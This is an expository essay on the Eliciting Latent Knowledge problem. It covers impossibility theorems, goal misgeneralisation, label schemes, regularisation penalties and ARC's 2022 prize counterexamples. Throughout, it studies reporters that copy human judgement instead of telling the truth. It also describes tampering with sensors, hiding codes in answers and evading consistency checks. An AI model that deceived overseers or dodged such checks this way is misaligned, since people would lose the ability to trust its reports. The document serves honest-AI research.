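Economists have a partial solution to a similar problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the bidders' goals are fixed and the auctioneer hands over the object to the winner. Someone using a reporter wants honest answers without giving the reporter anything in return, so training has to shape what the reporter aims for.

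### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation is close to what Christiano called a failure of motive generalisation. Friedl and colleagues use a definition in which the agent is optimal for the original goal on the training distributions. On new distributions, it does very badly on that goal but remains optimal for some other goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent could still get through the level, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the end and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in training.

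Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with more varied training. They placed the coin at random within the last 20 per cent of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. They could vary the training this way because they knew where the coin was. For a reporter, the equivalent would be a labelled case where the truth differs from what people conclude from the footage, but people who have only the footage can't supply such a label.

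### The two negative theorems

To apply this idea to ELK, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram, which rewards answers that match its own best guess. They call an agent that always gives that guess an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator is a person, this is the human simulator, but the evaluator could be any mechanism that checks answers. In their example, an agent judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples without error, so judging the code and predicting the engineer's labels are both optimal in training. However, she would miss subtle faults in code written to fool her.

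By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes "learnable mistakes" in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and is dishonest. A learnable mistake is a case where, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, as in the ten cases with the reflection. The proof is that the agent gets its reward for matching the evaluator, so the optimal policy is to give the evaluator's most likely verdict, and a robustly capable agent follows the optimal policy.

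To call the agent dishonest, Friedl and colleagues also have to show that it believes something other than what it reports. For this they rely on the result behind Theorem 4.1, which requires the agent to behave near-optimally over a wide range of shifts. An agent that did well only in training might share the evaluator's mistaken belief, in which case its wrong answers would be honest.

The impossibility result, Theorem 5.2, applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some on at least one distribution outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

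The proof compares two utility functions. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards the answer that matches the evaluator's. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are optimal for both functions there. An agent that is optimal for matching the evaluator on every distribution is therefore also optimal for telling the truth in training, so the strategy may produce it. Wherever the evaluator is mistaken, this agent gives the same mistaken answer.

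This counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent does very badly on some distribution. The simulator loses only two points of accuracy on the 1,000 new plans, but it would get every case wrong on a distribution made up entirely of invisible fakes. A search that keeps only the plans a simulator labels safe can produce something close to that distribution. This happens when the thief is too skilled for any real defence to work.

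### How strong is the impossibility result?

The result depends heavily on the term "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If we assume that a strategy is indifferent between all agents that are capable in training, we only need to show that the evaluation simulator is one of them, which is the equal-loss argument from 2021. The formal version makes the argument's assumptions explicit and extends it to evaluators other than people, but it adds no new reason to expect a simulator.

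Indifference in this sense partly depends on what the developers know. If somebody proved that gradient descent always finds the direct translator, the same training run would no longer count as indifferent, so the theorem would not apply to it. Real training also tends to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. In CoinRun the agent could have learned either goal, and it generally learned to run to the end of the level. That bias favoured the unintended goal, but a different method or task might favour the intended one.

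The theorem therefore doesn't establish how likely a dishonest reporter is. A strategy that produced an honest agent 999,999 times in a million would fail to guarantee honesty, as would a strategy that never did. Christiano and colleagues want a guarantee, so this is a serious result for them. A developer who would accept a small risk needs evidence about how often a strategy produces honest and dishonest reporters.

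*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the gap between the two reporters as empirical, not purely theoretical. Part of its evidence is that researchers have found, without using labels, directions in models' activations that carry information about truth. This suggests that models hold knowledge they don't express, but it doesn't show which reporter a given set of labels would produce. The paper proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, with the level included in its input, and then asking it in use to answer as if to an ideal evaluator. If a model is going to learn about its evaluator anyway, this is a sensible way to use what it learns. But nobody has labels from an ideal evaluator, so the same training data would fit both a model that told the truth when asked this way and one that imitated someone slightly more careful than the best evaluator it had seen.

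Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. This leaves out ontology mismatch, in which the predictor's concepts differ from people's. These assumptions don't weaken the impossibility result, because a guarantee is impossible even in this easier case, but they do limit Theorem 4.1. If the agent's model contained no variable for the diamond, Friedl and colleagues' definition wouldn't specify an honest answer to a question about it.

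Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that an answer affects the agent's reward and nothing else in the environment. That may hold while people are labelling cases, but it fails when the reporter's answers determine which plan the SmartVault carries out. Theorem 5.2 doesn't require this assumption.

The formal model does not represent what happens inside the agent. It treats two networks that behave identically under every shift as the same agent, and its training data include observations and rewards but not activations. A method that examined activations might give developers a reason to expect one reporter rather than the other. Friedl and colleagues do not offer a solution to ELK, but they suggest using interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to provide feedback in training.

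Their title is therefore broader than their result. They show that one class of training strategies can't guarantee honest answers, not that nobody can elicit latent knowledge. The abstract is closer but still too broad. In it, they write that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can produce an honest agent with certainty, but they leave out the condition of indifference. The theorem doesn't exclude a strategy that uses only feedback about behaviour and still reliably produces honest agents because of the network's architecture or the way gradient descent searches, though nobody has shown that one exists.

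## Can better labels rule out the reporter that copies human judgement?

The human simulator fits the training data because it works from the same evidence as the person who labels the cases. Labels from someone who knows more about a case could make it fit worse than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues try three sources of such labels in turn. Each source rules out the bad reporter that fit the previous labels, but they conclude that in the worst case some bad reporter fits the labels from all three.

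### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

In this scheme a trusted person operates the vault's actuators, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the label. The training data can now include tampering that no watcher could spot, which the original data had to leave out.

The operator has an advantage even over a watcher of equal ability. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and builds an attack on one of them. A watcher thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes that the camera is working. If watchers check three of the hundred at random, they will miss 97 per cent of such attacks. A human simulator that copies the watcher gives the wrong answer in those cases, which raises its training loss. The direct translator does better because the predictor usually has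 to represent the attack to forecast the faked footage.

But a reporter can get these labels right without translating anything. The operator's plan uses only ideas that people understand, so the reporter could simulate a much more thorough watcher who checks all 100 weaknesses. In terms of Bayes nets, it keeps the person's variables but makes better inferences with them. Perfect inference isn't feasible, because a watcher could take exponentially long to work out, for example, what a message encrypted by the operator says. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the reporter only has to make the best inference it can. If the predictor can work out which weakness the operator used, the reporter can too. If the operator fools the predictor, the direct translator is also wrong. So no labelled case favours the direct translator.

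The two reporters differ on attacks that people don't have the concepts to understand. Suppose a powerful search finds a way to corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that nobody has discovered. The thorough watcher checks all the known weaknesses, finds nothing, and says the diamond is safe.

A reporter trained on operators' labels still gives the same wrong answer if it simulates what the operator of this plan must have known. A human operator could only have found the plan by luck, and would be as surprised by its effect as the watcher.

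### Teaching the people who label

People could learn about transistors by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants could make this much faster. If the assistants discovered the fact about transistors and explained it, an operator could use it in a deliberate attack and label the result. A reporter limited to people's original concepts would get that case wrong.

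The assistants would have to be honest themselves. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate and iterated amplification, aim to ensure this by training the assistants only on tasks whose smallest parts a person can check. These methods may not work, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they do, to see whether ELK would still be a problem.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge suggests that gradient descent might reach some knowledge with fewer resources than science would need. Gradient descent changes a model whether or not anyone could follow the changes, while people change their beliefs in ways they understand, so there is no obvious reason why the two should be equally efficient. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.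 People might then have excellent predictions about biology but very little understanding of it.

Better labels don't rule out a reporter that makes the best inference it can from everything people could learn, with help, before the computing budget runs out. This reporter fits all the labels because they come from the same body of knowledge. It fails when the search exploits something the predictor has learned but people haven't.

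This situation is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues would accept an argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they don't see how to make one.

### The competitiveness requirement

The counterexample also depends on the competitiveness requirement, which allows a solution to ELK only a little more training computation than the unaligned benchmark. Ideally, the extra computation needed for honesty would become a smaller fraction of the benchmark's computation as systems grew.

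Suppose it costs $100 million to train the predictor and $5 billion to train assistants that could explain everything it has learned. A developer who can spend only another $10 million on honesty would have to stop long before people understood all of it. The budget limit matters because if the honest system cost fifty times as much, somebody would probably run the cheaper one.

With the full $5 billion, people could understand every attack that the predictor can represent. A reporter that copied the best-informed person would then be right whenever the direct translator was. Developers willing to pay much more could therefore avoid this counterexample, if this kind of knowledge can be explained to people at any price.

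Relaxing the limit only partly, to a budget of $1 billion, would reduce the number of attacks that the reporter misses, but a search for plans the reporter approves of could still find the rest.

### Imitative generalisation

People might also get the predictor's knowledge without discovering it themselves, through a search for the change to their beliefs that would make their predictions most accurate. Beth Barnes explains this idea in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), which draws on work with Christiano at OpenAI.

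In her example, developers have photographs labelled by dog breed, and every husky in them stands on snow. They want to label another set in which some huskies stand on grass, but their workers can't tell the breeds apart and have no guide. A network trained on the labelled photographs may learn to answer "husky" when the bottom of a picture has many white pixels. That rule fits the labels as well as the rule that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, but people would find the second rule far more plausible.

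Imitative generalisation makes use of that judgement. It searches for the set of written instructions, z, with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the labels. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person who accepted the instructions would give to label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ, and the sum covers all the labelled photographs. People can't judge every candidate, so models learn to predict both judgements from a sample. Once the search finds the best instructions, people use them to label some of the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels. Each model works only on the kind of case it was trained on, and people use the instructions to generalise from snow to grass.

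A less plausible rule can score higher if it fits the labels better. Suppose a person finds the fluffy-dog rule 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. The fluffy-dog rule then starts ahead by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 points, and wins if both rules fit the labels equally well. But each photograph whose label has a probability of 0.99 under the snow rule and 0.01 under the fluffy-dog rule gives the snow rule ln 99, or about 4.6 points, so two such photographs would put the snow rule ahead.

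Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Instructions containing everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long, and it is much less clear how to write instructions about protein folding. Barnes suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that neuron 327 detects dog ears. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. A note that called a snow detector a husky detector would fit the training photographs, but a person could see that ears, tail and coat contributed nothing to the detector and judge the note implausible. Nobody knows whether such notes could let a person use everything a network has learned. Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

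For the SmartVault, z is a change to the person's Bayes net, and its score depends on how well a person who adopted it would predict the footage. The search for z may use as much computation as training the benchmark does. If it succeeds, the person gets the best net that this much computation can find, operates the vault with it and labels the results. A reporter limited to what assisted science could discover with the same amount of computation would get some of those labels wrong.

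### When the best model has no diamond in it

The labels are useful only if the person can still say where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues hope the search would add something like the behaviour of transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the net that predicts the footage best contains neither concept. A person who adopted it could forecast what the screen will show but not say what is in the room. The net might also contain a variable called "diamond" with a changed meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

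People would find such a net implausible, which would lower its score. But this penalty stays the same however much footage there is, while any advantage in prediction grows with every clip. An advantage of only 0.01 points per clip would add up to 10,000 points over a million clips. For the penalty to outweigh that, people would have to find the net less plausible than its rival by a factor with more than 4,000 digits.

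This is the ontology mismatch that Friedl and colleagues leave out of their formal model. The standard example is a predictor that represents only atoms and empty space, while people think in terms of solid objects and liquids. The predictor has no variable for a diamond, so a translator would have to identify which arrangements of atoms are diamonds and check whether the room contains one.

Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but don't think such a deep mismatch in physics is very likely. They think it would be an unusually easy case if it did occur, because scientists could work out how atoms make up familiar objects. They also imagine a mismatch in the other direction, in which an AI system makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. The system should still be able to predict what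 individuals say, which is all a human simulator needs.

They worry most about mismatches that don't involve tidy levels. A predictor might mix rules of thumb with beliefs about particular things, or rely on a web of correlations that captures real patterns but contains nothing people would recognise as a concept. When they looked at large language models in 2021, they saw some structures they recognised and many they didn't. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet identified, but also that models might become harder to understand as they became more capable.

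A reporter may have to translate a mistaken concept. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the predictor represents viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If a terrorist poisoned all ten and people saw the same pattern of illness, it should say that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't treat a mistake about miasma as a clear failure, because the concept is too vague. But the example shows that a good translation has to match a word to the right cause, even when another cause would have the same visible effects.

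### Finding the right correspondence

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the part of ELK in which the predictor makes inferences in a probabilistic model and the main difficulty is finding how that model corresponds to the human one. They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with a much earlier interest in the problem. They didn't know whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent of ELK's remaining difficulty or only 5, because a predictor might also learn or plan internally, and those processes could contain further latent knowledge.

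People may be able to understand a model much faster than they could have discovered it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that we live in a simulation and that the aliens who run it give us the code, along with a program that shows the result as video. It might have taken us tens of thousands of years to work out the rules on our own. With the code and a video of ourselves, we might find the parts that correspond to familiar things in a few years. The right correspondence might seem obvious once we found it.

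If people could recognise the right correspondence, they could use it to train a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues want a way to recognise it in any model, and they don't know of one. If people just search for a correspondence that gives convincing answers, they may end up with a human simulator again.

The discussion around *implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose an algorithm could identify people's concepts from a small set of factual answers, and that this required understanding their values. The factual answers don't contain that understanding, so where would it come from? One reply is that it comes from assuming that each concept has a true boundary, and from repeatedly using cautious generalisation to approach it. Any algorithm that goes beyond its labels needs some assumption about how to do so, even for a question about a diamond,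 which probably doesn't involve anyone's values.

### Telling the model about its evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a method that doesn't need better labels. Developers describe the real evaluator in each training prompt, then describe an ideal one when they use the model. The paper argues that developers can describe how they give feedback more easily than they can give feedback that reflects exactly what they want.

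One experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on political writing from four viewpoints that ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The training prompts named the viewpoint, while the test prompts named an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training. An AI grader judged whether the model treated both sides alike in 1,350 new pairs of prompts.

In the other experiment, a user answered a one-digit sum, wrongly half the time, and the small model Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a basic reward of 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it. The number s, the evaluator's "suggestibility", varied from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and appeared in the prompt as a percentage. The test prompts gave a suggestibility of 0 per cent, lower than any in training.

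Both experiments included a model trained without descriptions and one trained with shuffled descriptions that didn't match the feedback. The table gives average percentages over five training runs for the political writing and nine for the sums.

| Training | Even-handed political answers | False positives on sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| No description | 49.8 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
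| Shuffled descriptions | 49.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct descriptions | 64.8 | 21.6 | 73.8 |

In the political experiment, training without descriptions lowered the model's even-handedness by about 32 points. Training with correct descriptions gave a score 15 points higher than that, so the descriptions prevented less than half of the drop. The model could already write even-handedly before this training, but it also refused more often, in 8.7 per cent of cases compared with 0.5 per cent after training with correct descriptions. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, is closely related to the model that wrote the training texts and may have favoured a similar style, so the paper treats these results only as a sign of the direction of the effect.

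The average for the sums combines six runs that learned to respond strongly to the description with three that remained sycophantic, meaning that they still tended to agree with the user. The untrained model's false positives and accuracy add up to 100 per cent, so the false positives appear to be a share of all answers. If so, that model accepted nearly every wrong answer.

This experiment was easier than ELK in two ways. First, half of the training range for suggestibility was below 1, where the model earned more for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it. The model had therefore already been trained with evaluators who rewarded the truth on the same kind of sum, and only had to continue the pattern. Second, the experimenters chose which version of the model to keep by testing it at a suggestibility of 0.25, outside the training range, which they could do because they knew the answers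 to the sums. The vault's owner can't compare versions of a reporter this way on undetectable tampering, because the owner doesn't have the correct answers.

As with ordinary labels, the training data can't show whether the model will tell the truth when the prompt describes an ideal evaluator. The model might learn which real people or graders each description refers to, and respond to the ideal description with the best judgement that any of them would make. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* acknowledges this possibility and leaves the question open, though it expects models to take the descriptions at face value to some extent because they give useful information about the feedback.

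The argument therefore still applies to this method. A reporter trained in the ordinary way has to extrapolate from cases people can judge to cases they can't, while this one has to extrapolate from real evaluators to an ideal one. That may be easier, because developers can rank real evaluators by how much they know. The vault's owner could label the same attacks with answers from a watcher, an operator and an operator with AI assistants, and name the source in each prompt. The reporter would then see many cases where a better-informed evaluator corrects a worse-informed one.

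A developer could test such a reporter by training it without the best-informed labels, asking it to answer as if to an ideal evaluator, and comparing its answers with those labels. A match would show that it can go one step beyond the evaluators it learned from. It might still fail on an attack many steps beyond them, or one that depended on concepts none of them had.

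## Can training favour the honest reporter when both fit the labels?

When a direct translator and a human simulator agree on every label, a regulariser could still favour the translator by penalising the way the simulator reaches its answers more heavily. If it did so reliably, the two would no longer score equally in training, and the impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues wouldn't apply.

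### How a penalty breaks the tie

Christiano and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that measures how good the reporter's answers are:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The number λ is positive and sets how much the penalty counts. In their sample code it is 0.1. Write L for the answer loss and R for the penalty, with a subscript T for the translator and S for the simulator. The translator has the lower total when

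λ(R_S − R_T) > L_T − L_S

If both reporters fit the labels equally well, the right-hand side is zero. Training then favours the translator whenever its penalty is lower, however small λ is.

Labelling errors make this harder. In the earlier example with ten wrong labels, the translator's average loss was about 0.046 higher than the simulator's. With λ at 0.1, the translator would have the lower total only if its penalty were more than 0.46 below the simulator's. A larger λ would shrink this required gap, but if λ is too large, a reporter that ignores the predictor and calls every plan safe will have the lowest total, because its penalty is so small.

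The penalty applies only to the reporter, which helps keep the method competitive. If training the reporter takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute adds only another tenth of the predictor's. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could make its forecasts worse.

### Penalising complexity

A direct translator might be simpler than a human simulator, because it only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a method of inference. For example, the translator doesn't need to contain the fact that thieves want diamonds, because the predictor has already predicted what the thief will do.

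Christiano and colleagues measure a reporter's complexity by the sum of the squares of its weights. They think other common methods, such as stopping training early, would have the same weakness. They also suggest training a reporter to answer only one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A translator for that question needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs the whole human model. Developers could then train a general reporter to agree with the narrow one.

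The weakness is that the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the translator's may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents solid bodies, a short definition is enough to count the people in a room. The definition gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields.

In a made-up example, a simulator always takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, and a translator takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 bit for each node in the predictor's Bayes net.

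| Nodes in the predictor | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| 1,000,000 | 101,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| 10,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |
| 100,000,000 | 10,001,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |

The two are equally long when 1,000 + 0.1N = 1,000,000, which gives N = 9,990,000 nodes. A developer who tried the penalty on predictors of up to a million nodes would get an honest reporter every time, but the same penalty would select a dishonest one for a predictor of ten million nodes. The developer could anticipate this only by measuring how fast the translator's length grew with predictor size.

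The flip depends on the translator growing in proportion to the predictor. If the translator instead took 1,000 bits plus 1,000 for every doubling in the number of nodes, it would need only about 24,000 bits at ten million nodes. It wouldn't reach a million bits until the predictor had 2⁹⁹⁹ nodes, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

For a plain question about a diamond, the translator seems unlikely to grow in proportion to the whole network. Much of what a larger network learns has nothing to do with diamonds, and the translator can ignore it. If a linear probe can read the answer from one layer, the translator needs only one weight for each activation in that layer. With 16,384 activations and 16-bit weights, that is about 262,000 bits, however many layers the network has. But slower growth would also cause a flip if the translator eventually outgrew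 the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example is unrealistic and can't continue indefinitely, since the physical world has finite complexity. They still find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks, whose inner workings look complicated.

Their Game of Life example shows how this growth could happen. To recognise an object, the translator has to store its pattern of live cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator stores only how objects behave, such as how fast one moves or how often it decays into another, and that description grows more slowly. With large enough objects, the translator could be more complex than the simulator.

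### When the predictor already models people

These comparisons assume that the simulator has to build its model of people from scratch. If it can reuse the predictor's model of people, it may be much simpler. If reuse cuts its length in the invented example from 1,000,000 bits to 10,000, the preference flips at 90,000 nodes. A linear probe could lose its advantage too, because a direction in the activations that tracks what people would say may be as easy to read as one that tracks what is true.

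Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a training method for this situation. His system had a single world model and two small heads that read from it, one to predict what a person would say and one to answer honestly. A preference for simple systems would normally remove the honest head, since the system can get a low loss without it. Christiano wanted the honest head to shorten the specification of the model of people by enough to offset its own length. Training would first set the honest head and everything else except the model of people. It would then consider only models of people whose answers matched the honest head's on a set of correctly labelled questions.

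Suppose the model of people takes 1,000,000 bits and the honest head takes 400,000. If the requirement to agree rules out so many models of people that picking the right one takes only 600,000 bits, the two together take 1,000,000 bits, the same as the model of people without the honest head. Labels from a more elaborate process, which is harder to imitate, might then lead training to favour honesty. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano on this proposal, describes many problems with the proposal and ways to fix some of them.

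Christiano also described a case that the method didn't seem to handle, in which the predictor and the person have different world models. An honest reporter needs a map from the predictor's states to the person's, but a simulator doesn't, since it works only from the footage. For the method to favour the honest reporter, the map would have to shorten the specification of the person's world model by at least the length of the map. Christiano doubted that it would. If people learn roughly the simplest model that predicts everyday observations well, that model already has a short specification, and a complicated map from a very different model may not shorten it. He wasn't very confident in this argument, but he thought the problem was real.

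By the time of the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues no longer thought the main difficulty was that the reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people. Even if a method prevented this, the reporter could learn its own model of people, which could be simpler than translation. They therefore looked for penalties that would still work if the reporter did this.

### Penalising computation time

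The simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer even a simple question. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the translator may only need to look up the result. This suggests a penalty equal to the time the reporter takes to answer.

The translator's running time can also grow with the predictor. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the translator must process a large share of them, the total computation may be large even if each node requires little. As the predictor grew, the translator would eventually take longer than a simulator whose running time stayed fixed.

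But a simulator that makes the best inference it can might need more and more time as the cases get harder, rather than a fixed amount. The translator could avoid that work by reusing what the predictor has already computed, and this advantage could last as predictors grew.

The penalty works only if the labelled cases contain hard inference problems that the predictor has solved. Encrypted messages don't qualify, because the predictor can't decrypt them either. Translation also has to save more time than any other shortcut the simulator could use. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to build such a dataset, but they can't rule one out, and they found this approach much more hopeful than the ones they considered earlier.

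They would also accept a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter sometimes gave other answers but still used translation internally. Training would then have had to discover how to translate, and developers might be able to extract the part that does it.

### Penalising dependence on late results

In the Bayes-net example, the predictor computes the forecast footage last. A translator can read the part that represents the diamond, which the predictor computes on the way to the footage, but a simulator needs the footage itself. Training could therefore penalise the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads.

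Suppose the predictor works through a 100-minute video in order. A thief takes the diamond at minute 40 and leaves a fake screen, which rips at minute 90. The translator can answer once the predictor has reached minute 40, but the simulator can't determine that a watcher will notice the theft until the predictor reaches minute 90.

The reporter might avoid the penalty by reading only the earliest activations and redoing the predictor's work itself, so training also has to penalise the reporter's own computation. Christiano and colleagues combine the two penalties into a simple one on the reporter's running time. Their predictor produces its state, z, from a list of random numbers, and each part of z depends on the parts before it. They give the reporter the random numbers instead of z, so to use a late part of z, the reporter has to recompute everything that part depends on.

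This penalty fails when it becomes clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true. For example, a thief might tamper with the camera at minute 10 so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, then decide at minute 40 whether to take it. The translator has to follow events up to minute 40, but another reporter can answer "safe" at minute 10, because it is already clear that nobody watching will think the diamond is gone.

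Training could produce a reporter that looks for either an argument that the diamond is safe or an argument that people will believe it is safe, and stops at whichever it finds first. This could happen if the shortcut saved time on the labelled cases, since both kinds of argument lead to the right answer when the labels are correct. This reporter is worse than one that is merely slow to notice tampering, because successful tampering gives it an argument that people will believe the diamond is safe, which lets it stop early.

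### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for the diamond by testing whether the 38th node equals the 187th, and that test would be meaningless in a predictor whose nodes stood for other things. A simulator only has to find the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalising a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

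Nobody can count those predictors directly, so the algorithm starts from the real predictor and adjusts its weights to find the simplest alternative for which the reporter's answers still look reasonable. The penalty is roughly the reporter's complexity plus the real predictor's complexity, minus the alternative's. A long translator can therefore offset its length if its answers look reasonable only for a complex predictor.

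In a hypothetical example, the predictor is 2,000,000 bits long, the translator 1,500,000 and the simulator 1,000,000. The simplest predictor that fits the translator takes 1,200,000 bits, while a trivial predictor of almost no length fits the simulator. Each reporter's penalty is its own length plus the difference in length between the actual predictor and the simplest one that fits the reporter. The penalty is therefore 1,500,000 + 800,000 = 2,300,000 bits for the translator and about 1,000,000 + 2,000,000 = 3,000,000 bits for the simulator. This penalty favours the translator even though it is 50% longer than the simulator.

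The simulator could imitate the translator's dependence on the real predictor by storing a description of that predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it detected a different one. It would need only occasional spot checks, which take little time. In this example the trick doesn't help, because storing the description takes 2,000,000 bits and the penalty stays at 3,000,000.

Storing the predictor does help the simulator if the predictor is large but easy to describe. A simulation of physics, for example, may have an enormous number of nodes that all follow the same few laws. If such a predictor takes only 10,000 bits to describe, the simulator that stores it has a penalty of about 1,010,000 bits. The translator's penalty is at least its own length of 1,500,000 bits, so training favours the simulator.

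This counterexample is open to doubt, because predicting a world with people in it takes more than the laws of physics. The predictor also needs information about which arrangements of atoms are likely, including everything it has learned about human psychology, and that information takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, since the simulator also accounts for the part of the predictor that describes people, but they leave the question open.

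### Penalising inconsistent answers

Each of the simulator's answers may look reasonable when a person checks them one at a time, but the answers may contradict each other. For example, it might report tampering in one case but not in an almost identical one, only because a ripped screen was visible in the first.

Some inconsistencies show up only as patterns across many cases. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the system stops him. Across all the plans, there is a 1 per cent chance that the system stops him and a 1 per cent chance that it tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans also have a feature X, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. The predictor has learned that X helps to corrupt the camera, and gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent when X is present. People can see X but don't know what it does, so they still give tampering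 a probability of 1 per cent.

When X is present, the predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. Each time it does, the simulator reasons as a person would. Either the system stopped the thief or it tampered with the camera, and the two seem equally likely. Over many cases, the two reporters give these average probabilities:

| When X is present | Translator | Simulator |
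|---|---|---|
| The system tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | at most 0.5% |

The simulator's two events almost never happen together, though they would in about 6 per cent of cases if they were independent. This is because the simulator uses each event to explain the same picture and rarely needs both. The translator's figures are consistent with independence, since 1 per cent of 49 per cent is about 0.5 per cent. Penalising suspicious correlations like the simulator's would therefore favour the translator.

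The algorithm calculates the penalty by running the reporter on the same questions for many randomly chosen cases and having a person judge how plausible the pattern of answers is. If the reporter has no information about which other cases its answers must match, it may be very hard for it to produce false answers that are consistent. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result in complexity theory that a weak checker can verify far more by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

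However, a simulator could correct its answers to pass the test. It would look for features like X that reveal it as a simulator, find the direction of the suspicious correlation, and shift its answers the other way. It might even appear more consistent than the translator. To find the direction, it has to detect where the person's expectations differ from the predictor's, and running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation. But a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same errors. If the predictor were a trillion times as large as the human model, the simulator could run this intermediate model many times and still use less computation than the translator.

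This reply works only if such an intermediate model exists and catches the errors that matter. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument as far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may give the translator a large computational advantage.

### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals and received 197, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, a total of $274,000. To win, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed so far, but it didn't have to solve the problem. ARC had a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals. Many entrants came up with ideas that ARC had already considered.

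One group of entries rewarded reporters whose answers varied more. When two plans produce identical footage but only one keeps the diamond safe, only the translator's answers differ. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think the diamond 70 per cent likely to be safe. The reporter turns the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "safe" if the number is below 0.7 and "stolen" otherwise. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, but that variation has nothing to do with the diamond. On labelled cases people are nearly certain, so the random choice almost always agrees with the label.

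A popular way to improve on this was to reward answers that were useful to a second AI system, such as one that had to guess the predictor's activations, since random answers would be much less useful to it. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center replied that answers about some facts could still carry a code, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Whether tampering took place could itself be one of those facts.

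Other entries penalised reporters that a second model could easily adapt to predict people's behaviour. But training could produce a simulator that avoids this penalty by scrambling its workings so that no other model can use them.

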